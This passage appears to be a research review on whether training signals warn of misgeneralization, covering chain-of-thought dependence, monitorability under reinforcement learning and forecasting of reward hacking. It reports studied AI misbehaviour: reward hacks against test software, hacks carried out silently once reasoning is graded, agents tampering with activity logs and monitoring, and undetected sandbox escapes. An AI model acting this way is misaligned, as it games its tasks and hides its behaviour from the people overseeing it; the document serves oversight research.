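The puzzles also seem to allow a shortcut. Jin and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 to answer with no reasoning. It solved 80% of the original puzzles, where guessing would solve 50%, but its responsiveness was only 0.3%. Something in the puzzles must let a model choose well without using the fact that decides the answer. It is unclear what, but a rule based on it would fit the definition of misgeneralization, because the rule would work on the original puzzles and fail when the deciding fact changes.

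The pattern also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, whose responsiveness fell by 42 points while its accuracy rose during the same stages of the curriculum. Models trained with CODI, which barely responded to edits from the start, had no comparable transition because CODI gives them all six latent steps at once.

To test whether the transition or just longer training caused the loss, the researchers kept GPT-2 at two latent steps for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then fell from 65% to 44% in the first epoch with three latent steps. On puzzles that take exactly three steps, which had just lost their last written step, it fell from 63% to 25%. This is good evidence that removing the text caused the loss. The loss was also abrupt, coming at a point set by the schedule with no clear decline in responsiveness beforehand. Someone using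 this curriculum would know when to check for a loss, but most training has no such schedule.

### Did the hidden states lose influence first?

Jin and colleagues also measured how much the latent steps mattered by replacing all the latent states with random numbers of the same overall size and counting how often the answer changed. In the main run, the answer changed 13.9% of the time at epoch 6, 6.5% at epoch 15, 3.8% at epoch 20 and 0% at epoch 48. In all three runs, the rate roughly halved between epochs 6 and 15, before the sharp drop in responsiveness.

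The early-warning hypothesis predicts that order, but it is weak evidence for a warning. At epoch 15 even the shortest puzzles still had one written step, so the model may have relied mostly on the text and little on the latent states. The model was also becoming more accurate and probably more confident, which would make its answers harder to disturb. The delayed run shows that responsiveness could stay high for at least six more epochs, so a low reading would not have shown when the loss would come.

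The measure also failed to separate the puzzles that went wrong from those that didn't, because the latent states lost most of their influence in both groups. The researchers measured this influence by how much the random numbers reduced the model's preference for its answer on edited puzzles. Between epochs 15 and 48, the typical reduction fell from 1.93 to 0.13 on 41 puzzles where the model followed the edit at both checkpoints, and from 1.71 to 0.20 on 68 puzzles where it returned to the old answer.

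This influence doesn't always decline. The researchers trained two more models on the same school arithmetic problems, one to choose between two answers and the other to write the number itself. In the two-choice model, replacing the latent states with random numbers changed 32% of answers at the first checkpoint and 10% at the last. In the open-ended model, the share rose from 64% to 87%. The two models' percentages aren't directly comparable, because an open-ended answer can change in many more ways, but that doesn't explain why one model's share fell while the other's rose.

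Perhaps a choice between two options offers more shortcuts. Jin and colleagues are cautious about this, because they trained the two models separately and the two-choice version also added wrong options to the questions. They did not test either model with edits, so it isn't known whether the two-choice model also stopped following the facts. Its latent reasoning was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning (86.8% against 82.8%), while the open-ended model's was less accurate (35.6% against 44.6%). Latent reasoning therefore had the higher accuracy only in the two-choice format, where the latent states mattered less and less.

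### Forty tasks under reinforcement learning

Most current reasoning models write out their reasoning and learn from rewards for correct answers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, this way on 40 separate tasks with automatic checks, such as rotating a grid of numbers, solving small sudokus and finding the shortest path. Causal importance, which measures how far cutting the reasoning short shifts the answer, fell on 19 of the tasks. Sufficiency, which measures whether a second model can reach an answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17.

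Neither measure fell on most tasks, but many tasks ended with very low scores. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had mostly settled on its answer before writing anything. On a grid-transformation task, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that named the operations without carrying them out. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, the reasoning for a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up as the phrase "reasoning process here", a placeholder the model had copied from its instructions.

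Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. This threshold isn't general, because both measures also rose when Yu and colleagues used the same training on hard mathematics problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. In a 7-billion-parameter model, changes in accuracy had little relation to changes in either measure.

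The main comparison has only two points, before and after training, so it can't show whether the measures fell early or late, or whether they fell before anything else changed. The most nearly continuous record covers eight tasks, which the researchers chose because both measures had ended near zero. On average, causal importance fell quickly from about 0.10 to 0.05 and stayed there, while accuracy rose, then levelled off at around 30%. In runs that began with fine-tuning on enough worked solutions, causal importance rose instead, and accuracy reached roughly 50–63%.

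An early fall in causal importance might therefore warn that a run will stall. But the worked solutions could have raised accuracy and causal importance separately, and because the tasks were chosen for ending badly, they can't show how often an early fall leads to a bad ending. Stalling is also a different problem from misgeneralization, and a developer would see it in the accuracy curve anyway.

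A rise in these measures isn't always reassuring either. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) describes two models trained with reinforcement learning on medical calculations. The researchers gave each model's reasoning to five other models and recorded their answers. After training, the five agreed with one another more often in both cases, but in one case their answers were no more accurate than before.

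### Right answers that contradict the reasoning

A more obvious failure is a chain of thought that argues for one answer and ends with another. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *CLARITY* while training a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions from a Chinese legal examination. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the reasoning agreed with the final choice. The share of contradictory responses rose from 7% to 31% during training. Accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 29.3% to 58.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model in their main experiments. On medical questions, contradictions rose from about 11% to 19%.

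Two kinds of contradiction account for most of the increase. In one, the reasoning supported several options but the final answer included only some of them. In the other, the final answer was an option the reasoning had not supported. Contradictions were more common when the answer was wrong (42%) than when it was right (23%), so a contradiction is some reason to distrust an individual response.

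Lin and colleagues also ran a test directly relevant to misgeneralization, in which they regrouped statements from different legal exam questions. The options in an exam question are often related, so a model that recognizes one may be able to work out the rest without understanding the law. Regrouping the statements prevented this. On the original questions, the share of responses that were both correct and free of contradictions rose from 28.5% before training to 45.0% after it. On the regrouped questions, it rose only from 14.5% to 14.6%.

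This would be expected if much of the improvement came from shortcuts. The figures somewhat overstate the evidence for that, because they count every contradictory response as a failure, and after training about 45% of the responses to regrouped questions were contradictory. Accuracy may well have improved if contradictions aren't counted as failures. The regrouped test was also run only on models before and after training, so it can't show whether the contradictions appeared before the shortcut did.

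### Why rewards can favour flawed reasoning

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a simple explanation of how accuracy and reasoning can separate. Let a be the probability that an attempt contains valid reasoning, and let e be the probability that a flawed attempt reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, then:

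expected reward = a + e × (1 − a)

Suppose a is 0.6 and e is 0.1. The expected reward is 0.64, and about 6% of the correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. If training raises e to 0.5 and leaves a unchanged, the reward rises to 0.80 and the flawed share to 25%. Accuracy rises by 16 points, although the model reasons no better than before. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a model had to find a counterfeit coin and began by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, from which it could learn nothing useful. It still gave the correct answer, a minimum of two weighings.

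But the same formula shows why ordinary training may improve reasoning. A valid attempt always earns the reward and a flawed one earns it only some of the time, so training also tends to raise a. Ye and colleagues' own audits support this more than they support the warning. Claude, a language model, judged that 26% of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's correct answers contained flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning, and 8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The two audits covered different samples, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

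Other studies of training on mathematics are less encouraging, but they don't show reasoning eroding. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20–40% of various models' correct attempts contained flawed reasoning at the start, and that the share stayed near 30% during training while accuracy rose. As correct answers became more common, so did flawed attempts that earned a reward. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind audit in which people, rather than a language model, found spurious reasoning in 32 of 100 correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model after ordinary training. There is no matching figure from before training, so the share may have risen or fallen.

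A difference in e may explain why these results differ from those of the legal examination. Flawed reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer when a question offers a few options than when it requires a number. If e does explain the difference, a developer should most expect accuracy to rise through bad reasoning when training on multiple-choice questions.

### Some tasks don't need the reasoning

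A low reading on a measure of dependence may be harmless if the model can do the task without writing anything. Yu and colleagues checked this by training further models to answer directly. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the direct models did about as well as the models that wrote their reasoning, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the remaining tasks, the models that wrote their reasoning did 18 points better. So the lowest readings came mostly from tasks where the writing was unnecessary. Low dependence on such a task is very weak evidence of which rule the model has learned, because neither the intended rule nor a shortcut needs writing there.

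Dependence may also fall simply because a model gets better. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted a mistake in one step of a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. On school arithmetic, where the model normally got 86.5% of questions right, the mistake led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, where the model normally got 57.9% right, the mistake led to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. The kind of mistake mattered much less than the difficulty of the task.

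Jia and Mu compared tasks rather than checkpoints, but training also makes a task easier for the model. Dependence might therefore decline across checkpoints simply because the model has learned to do the arithmetic without writing out the steps. It would be odd to call this erosion, because the model that depends most on its reasoning in their test is the one that follows a mistake to the wrong answer.

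More accurate models can depend more on their written reasoning when the task can't be done without it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) used puzzles in which four letters sit in four boxes and trade places up to 24 times. The models wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Xin changed one of these arrangements and checked whether the rest of the working and the answer followed the change. In the Qwen3 family, they followed it 16–18% of the time for the smallest models and 97–100% for the largest. No model could handle four or more swaps without writing them down, so a better model had to depend more on its written steps. On this task, a drop in dependence would be much harder to attribute to greater ability than a drop on school arithmetic.

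Nobody seems to have seen such a drop in dependence during training. Xin tried to follow the measure across checkpoints of another model family, OLMo 2, but none of those models tracked the boxes well enough for the measure to mean much. Comparing finished models with their versions before post-training offers some limited reassurance. From 4 billion parameters upward, post-training changed dependence by less than 3 percentage points on problems where the model's own working had been correct up to the edit.

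### Some declines are temporary

Even a real mismatch between answers and reasoning may disappear with more training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as writing down the heights of three people and then naming the tallest. They measured the gap between how often the answer was right and how often both the answer and all the written steps were right.

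The gap between how often the models got the answer right and how often they got the steps right began near zero, because they could do neither. It opened when they started to give correct answers with missing or wrong steps, and closed as the steps became correct too. On harder versions of the tasks, the gap was larger and took longer to close. Someone who stopped training when the gap opened would have rejected models that learned to write correct steps with more training.

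Part of the gap may be luck, since a model that names one of three people at random is right a third of the time. The recovery may also depend on how Pengmei and colleagues trained the models. Their training examples included the correct steps, so training directly pushed the models to get those steps right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not do this, so there is less reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

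Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning examples can produce a similar dip in ordinary test scores. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects during training. Scores in science, programming and following instructions often fell at first, then rose above their starting level. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 44% on a set of graduate-level science questions before fine-tuning and 63% at the end. Responses became much longer during the dip and shorter again during the recovery, so a developer watching either test scores or response length early in training could have raised a false alarm.

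The recovery depended on good training data and a capable model, and it did not extend to safety. Waiting for scores to recover would not have revealed that the fine-tuned models had become more willing to produce harmful content, sometimes after reasoning that it was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues found that this happened much more when the training examples included long reasoning.

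### Is responsiveness just accuracy on a harder test?

The most direct evidence in Jin and colleagues' experiment comes from pairs of original and edited puzzles, but plain accuracy on the edited puzzles would have revealed the same problem at the same checkpoint. It fell from 60.7% to 27.9% between epochs 11 and 20, so a developer would only have needed to include those puzzles in the test set. Comparing the answers within each pair helps diagnose the problem by showing that the model kept its old answer when the deciding fact changed, which an overall score would not show.

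Skill and dependence are hard to separate in other tests too. Across the 25 models Xin tested, the rate at which answers followed an edit correlated at 0.99 with the rate at which the models' own steps were correct. A model that can't track the boxes can't carry a change forward either. When Xin counted only problems where the model's steps had been correct up to the edit, dependence still rose with size among the capable models, so the measure mostly, but not only, reflects skill.

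The gap between two measures can also widen without either getting worse. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same logic problem twice, and how often its answer stayed the same when the problem was presented differently. Reinforcement learning raised consistency on repeated problems from 64.8% to 93.7% and consistency across presentations from 57.3% to 73.3%. The gap grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points. On a chart of the gap alone, this might look like a decline, even though the model had become less sensitive to presentation.

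Measuring causal importance and replacing latent states both avoid the objection, because neither requires knowing the correct answer. In principle, they could reveal a change that no available test question does. But declines in these measures are also the hardest to interpret, because a model can stop depending on its reasoning steps either when it has mastered a task or when it has found a shortcut.

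## Does the chain of thought reveal less as reinforcement learning goes on?

A model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave out what a developer most needs to know, such as that it took its answer from a hint. Monitorability is the extent to which the reasoning discloses such facts, and it is usually scored by multiplying a monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not directly push the reasoning to reveal more or less.

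### Early gains that level off

Even so, monitorability changes during training. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Guan and colleagues both saw it improve early on. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, write that in both cases longer training often led to a plateau or a decline. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which summarizes Guan and colleagues' work, reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The one late fall that Guan and colleagues later examined closely turned out to be noise. The 2025 evidence therefore supports an early rise better than a later fall.

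Xiong and colleagues looked for the pattern in two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both could already write long chains of thought. The researchers trained separate copies for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (requests with constraints that a program can check) or mixtures of these. Most of their tests planted hints, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, read the reasoning and acted as the monitor. The table gives the average change for the two models on tests of science, code, medicine and general knowledge:

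| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early in every case, and scores fell afterwards when training used mathematics alone. But Xiong and colleagues' calculation exaggerates this contrast, because it measures the early gain from the starting score to the highest score in the first 300 steps, then measures the later change from that same peak. If a model's true score stayed at 0.30, for example, random error could produce readings of 0.30 at the start, then 0.27, 0.35 and 0.33 by step 300, and 0.28, 0.34 and 0.31 after it. The early gain would be 0.05 and even the best later reading would be 0.01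 below the peak, so an unchanged model would seem to have improved and then stalled.

Most of the early gains in the table are too large for this to be the whole explanation, but the loss of 0.04 could be noise. The researchers kept a test if its hints changed at least 5% of the model's answers, so a test with 200 answers could qualify with only 10 changed. One more or fewer correct flag among those 10 would change the monitor's detection rate by 0.1. Averaging over several tests and two models reduces this noise, but a developer would still be unwise to stop a run over a drop of 0.04.

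### The training data matters more than the model's ability

The direction of the change also depended on the data. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code questions and on a test for deliberately poor answers. A developer who tested only on the subject of the training data would have missed most of that decline. But scores on the science, code and general tests tended to rise and fall together across checkpoints, so a developer may not need a separate test for every subject. Mathematics scores followed the others less closely, perhaps because many of the questions required a free-form answer and a different kind of hint.

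Instruction-following data raised monitorability the most. Xiong and colleagues took models that had trained for 600 steps on everything else and trained them for 600 more on instruction following alone. Peak monitorability reached 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for copies trained without that data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those copies had 800 steps of training instead of 1,200. Still, it shows that changing the data late in training can raise monitorability again after it has plateaued.

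Accuracy is not a reliable guide to monitorability. Accuracy rose through most of the runs, but its correlation with monitorability was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others. The DeepSeek copy trained only on instruction following became more monitorable while its general performance got much worse. Skill at following instructions did not cause this gain in monitorability, because among models without that training, the better instruction followers were no more monitorable.

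Monitorability can depend as much on a run's settings as on how long the run lasts. In a smaller experiment with the DeepSeek model and mathematics data, average monitorability was 0.36 when training responses were limited to 4,096 tokens and 0.29 when the limit was 8,192, although performance was slightly better with the higher limit. Average monitorability was 0.39 with training on easy problems and 0.21 with training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model rarely solves hard problems, so it receives too few rewards to settle into a consistent way of reasoning. If a developer allows longer responses or moves to harder problems partway through a run, as is common, monitorability might fall for reasons unrelated to the goals or behavior the model is learning.

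### Narrower outputs and more attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues propose two explanations for the early gains. The first is that reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a model is likely to write. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, while a 99% to 1% choice has about 0.06. Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually more monitorable. For the DeepSeek model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was −0.82. A model that has settled on a few regular patterns of reasoning may be easier for a monitor to read.

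The second explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The more monitorable checkpoints attended more to the prompt while generating both the reasoning and the answer, but they attended less to the reasoning while generating the answer.

These correlations are weak evidence of causation, since entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning regardless of what else changes. Xiong and colleagues also caution that a shift in attention doesn't prove that the model uses the information differently.

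If the second explanation is right, the score can rise even if the reasoning played no part in the answer. The tests put the hint in the prompt, and a model that pays more attention to the prompt will probably mention the hint more often, so the monitor catches more cases. Xiong and colleagues call this a "false sense of monitorability". These mentions still help the monitor, but they may not last, because a model that doesn't need its written reasoning to reach the answer could stop mentioning the hint without losing any reward.

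To check whether the gains in monitorability were only a habit of repeating the prompt, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a piece of reasoning and looked at whether the model's answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on monitorability mostly scored well on this test too, which suggests that the gains were more than repetition. The DeepSeek model gave a similar result on mathematics but a less consistent one on general questions.

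### Change between model generations

People who say that AI models are becoming harder to monitor are usually comparing each new model with its predecessors, not tracking one model through training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from those tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

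One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A reader of the chain of thought cannot examine work that a model does entirely in its activations.

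The developers have reported this too. OpenAI says in its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than previous versions.

None of this shows that monitorability fell while any of these models was in training. Successive models differ in pretraining data, size and architecture as well as reinforcement learning, so comparing finished models mixes these effects. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tries to separate them by tracking two proxies: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains, which is called controllability.

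The first proxy depends heavily on pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a base model, which has finished pretraining but not post-training, predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of the same relationship from several sources and asks every frontier developer to publish its own figures. Astra's architecture may also have contributed. The post cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each token.

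OpenAI concludes from the two proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up, although it calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can reason without writing may still write out its reasoning when it has room to.

A loss of monitorability during pretraining is easy to miss when watching checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run. Suppose the previous model had a monitorability score of 0.7 throughout reinforcement learning, and the new one has a score of 0.5 throughout. The new model's scores would show no decline, so the developer would have to compare its first checkpoint with the previous model on the same tests. The system card for Astra makes a similar comparison between finished models, using OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

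Monitors that read only a model's actions don't seem to make up for a less revealing chain of thought. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the test episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide.

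### Controllability as a warning sign

Researchers study controllability because they can measure it before a model has hidden anything. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* explains that deliberate evasion is hard to test directly, since current models seem to have little reason to evade monitors and may fail or confess when they do have one. The researchers therefore gave models real tasks with explicit instructions about what could appear in the reasoning, and counted how often the models complied. They recommend that frontier laboratories track controllability in future models.

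In March 2026, OpenAI reported compliance rates from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. Larger models complied somewhat more often, while more post-training and longer reasoning quickly reduced compliance, which suggested that reinforcement learning was protective. But OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Both results can be true, because the effect could depend on the model and on what the training rewards, but they rule out a simple rule that more reinforcement learning makes the chain of thought safer to rely on.

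AISI's tests suggest that models' control over their chain of thought is improving from one generation to the next. Recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The trend isn't smooth. In October, Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any newer model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

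A rise in controllability could give early warning of real concealment, because a model that can't keep a topic out of its reasoning when asked will probably have trouble doing so on its own initiative. However, no study here has measured a lead time, and models may never use the ability. AISI's results come only from models given explicit instructions, and its report includes no figure for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

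OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. A test that mentions monitoring at one checkpoint but not at another could therefore cause the drop in disclosure that it measures.

### When the reward depends on the text

When a reward depends on what the reasoning contains, a model can earn more by changing what it writes, whether or not its behaviour also changes. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a post from Google DeepMind, notes that penalizing problematic reasoning can teach a model to hide that reasoning and keep the behaviour. Earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes the chain of thought harder to monitor. The post addresses this disagreement by comparing the reward for the output with the reward for the chain of thought. The two can conflict, be orthogonal (independent) or be aligned.

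They conflict when the output that earns the most reward normally requires reasoning that the text reward punishes. Take an invented programming task in which an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and cheating always passes the automatic check. The table shows the average reward with and without a penalty of 0.7 for reasoning that mentions cheating:

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty on the text |
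|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, training rewards cheating more than honest work, whether or not the model discloses it. The penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honest work, so a model that always writes about its cheating will learn to cheat less. But silent cheating earns the most reward, so if the model ever does it, further training will reinforce it.

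This matches what OpenAI researchers found in 2025, when they rewarded agents for reasoning that a monitor judged acceptable. A moderate amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intentions in their reasoning. A developer who checked only the early checkpoints would have concluded that the method worked.

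Rewards are orthogonal when meeting one does not affect the other, as when a developer rewards both correct answers and tidy paragraphs. The framework gives no reason to expect such training to make the chain of thought reveal less. Aligned rewards should make it reveal more, because the text that earns the reward also reveals what the model is doing.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes something close to an aligned reward. It adds a stage of training that rewards reasoning for reducing a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. This stage needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons, one of which was earlier training against a monitor. The result shows that a reward on the text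 need not be harmful and that some losses are reversible. But reasoning can help a reader predict what a model will do without giving the true reason for it, so an improvement on this objective is not complete evidence of candour.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. Letting the grader see the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to disclose less, although the evidence is only one pair of small runs.

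Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not prevent the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can have a similar effect, through two mechanisms. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize to safe-looking reasoning. Second, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. This applies mostly when responses are graded on how acceptable they look. Grading whether a sum is correct puts much less pressure on a model to make its reasoning look safe.

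### An accidental test at OpenAI

OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it still expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would make it less revealing.

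*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused about the models' risk, though this figure is a personal judgement.

The incident and Google's small run need not conflict. The effect of grading the chain of thought should depend on how much of the reward came from that grading and how often it penalized something that the output reward encouraged. If either was small, the models had little to gain from writing less openly. Standard tests could also miss a narrow change, since a model might leave out only the kind of reasoning that its graders had penalized and still mention a planted hint.

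### A failing monitor is not a misgeneralizing model

A fall in monitorability is direct evidence that the chain of thought has become less informative. It does not directly show whether the model is also learning the wrong rule, since either can happen without the other. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning about it remained transparent, so a measure of disclosure would not have raised an alarm. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the opposite possibility, that models are getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

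A drop in monitorability can be stronger or weaker evidence of misgeneralization, depending on its cause. If monitorability drops because the model can now do the task without writing out its reasoning, or because the developer raised the limit on response length, the drop is almost no evidence about which rule the model is following. A drop that appears only when the grader can see the reasoning is more worrying. The model benefits from hiding something only if the output reward favours behaviour that the grader punishes, so the drop suggests that the two rewards conflict and that training may be encouraging something its designers don't want. Even then, the drop is evidence about the training setup, and someone would still have to examine the model's behaviour to find out what it had learned.

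Falling disclosure also distorts other warning signs drawn from the chain of thought. Suppose a given number of attempts had produced 100 hacks at the start of Google's small run. With 11.2% of them silent, the chain of thought would have revealed about 89. If hacks then increased by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the same number of attempts would have produced 126 at the end. With 36.4% of those silent, the chain of thought would have revealed about 80. A developer who counted hacks by reading the chain of thought would have recorded a 10% decrease, even though hacking had increased by 26%.

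## Does reasoning about the grader appear before reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training without doing the intended task. A model must know something about its grader to exploit it deliberately, such as which mistakes the grader overlooks, even if the model never mentions its hacks. If that knowledge builds up before hacking becomes common, a developer could get a warning by asking the model about the grader. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this idea on models learning to write code. They use the title's initials, PRIME, for a model's ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and work out how to exploit the difference.

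### A coding model and its flawed tests

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, by reinforcement learning on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The proxy reward, the imperfect score used in training, was the fraction of an incomplete set of tests that the model's program passed. The researchers kept a complete set of tests out of training and used it to calculate a gold reward, a fuller measure of performance on the intended task.

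The software that ran the incomplete tests had three weaknesses, all known to the researchers. A program could return an object that counted as equal to everything, so any comparison with the correct answer succeeded. It could also end early in a way the software treated as a pass, or use a configuration file to change how the tests ran. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests. Hacking counted as sustained once at least 25% of solutions were hacks at two evaluations in a row.

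Beigi and colleagues divided PRIME into correctness self-assessment, proxy recognition (predicting what the grader will accept) and exploit reasoning (naming a way for a bad solution to pass). They measured each one in three ways:

- **Chain of thought.** Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning behind each solution and scored it from 0 to 5 on each component.
- **Direct questions.** The researchers showed every checkpoint the same problems and solutions, without the test results, and asked one question per component. The same two judges scored the replies.
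- **Activations.** They built a concept vector for each component from examples with high-scoring and low-scoring replies, then measured each checkpoint's activations along that direction.

The table shows when each component crossed a fixed threshold:

| | Activations | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 96 | Step 103 |

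Sustained hacking began near step 164, about 60 steps after the direct questions detected exploit reasoning. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the questions detected was missing from the chain of thought.

That gap may exaggerate how much the model was leaving unsaid. The question about exploits asks whether there is a concrete way for the solution to pass "a proxy evaluator despite failing the intended task", which practically gives the model the idea. A model could answer well without having considered exploits while writing its own solutions. The questions therefore measure what a model can work out when prompted rather than what it was already thinking.

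"Before hacking" also means before hacking was frequent. In one example, at step 40, the model submitted an object that compares equal to anything as its answer to a sorting problem, and in its reasoning it described this as a legitimate solution. So at least some hacks came well before the exploit-reasoning score crossed its threshold.

### The best evidence for a forecast

To get a single warning signal, Beigi and colleagues calculated a joint score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's replies to all three questions scored at least 4 out of 5. On average across runs, the score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and say that nearby thresholds give the same order of events, though the lead would change.

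A more demanding test is whether the joint score predicts future hacking among checkpoints that currently hack equally often. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset of sustained hacking by both quantities, then recorded the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Joint score now | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now in between | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
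| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

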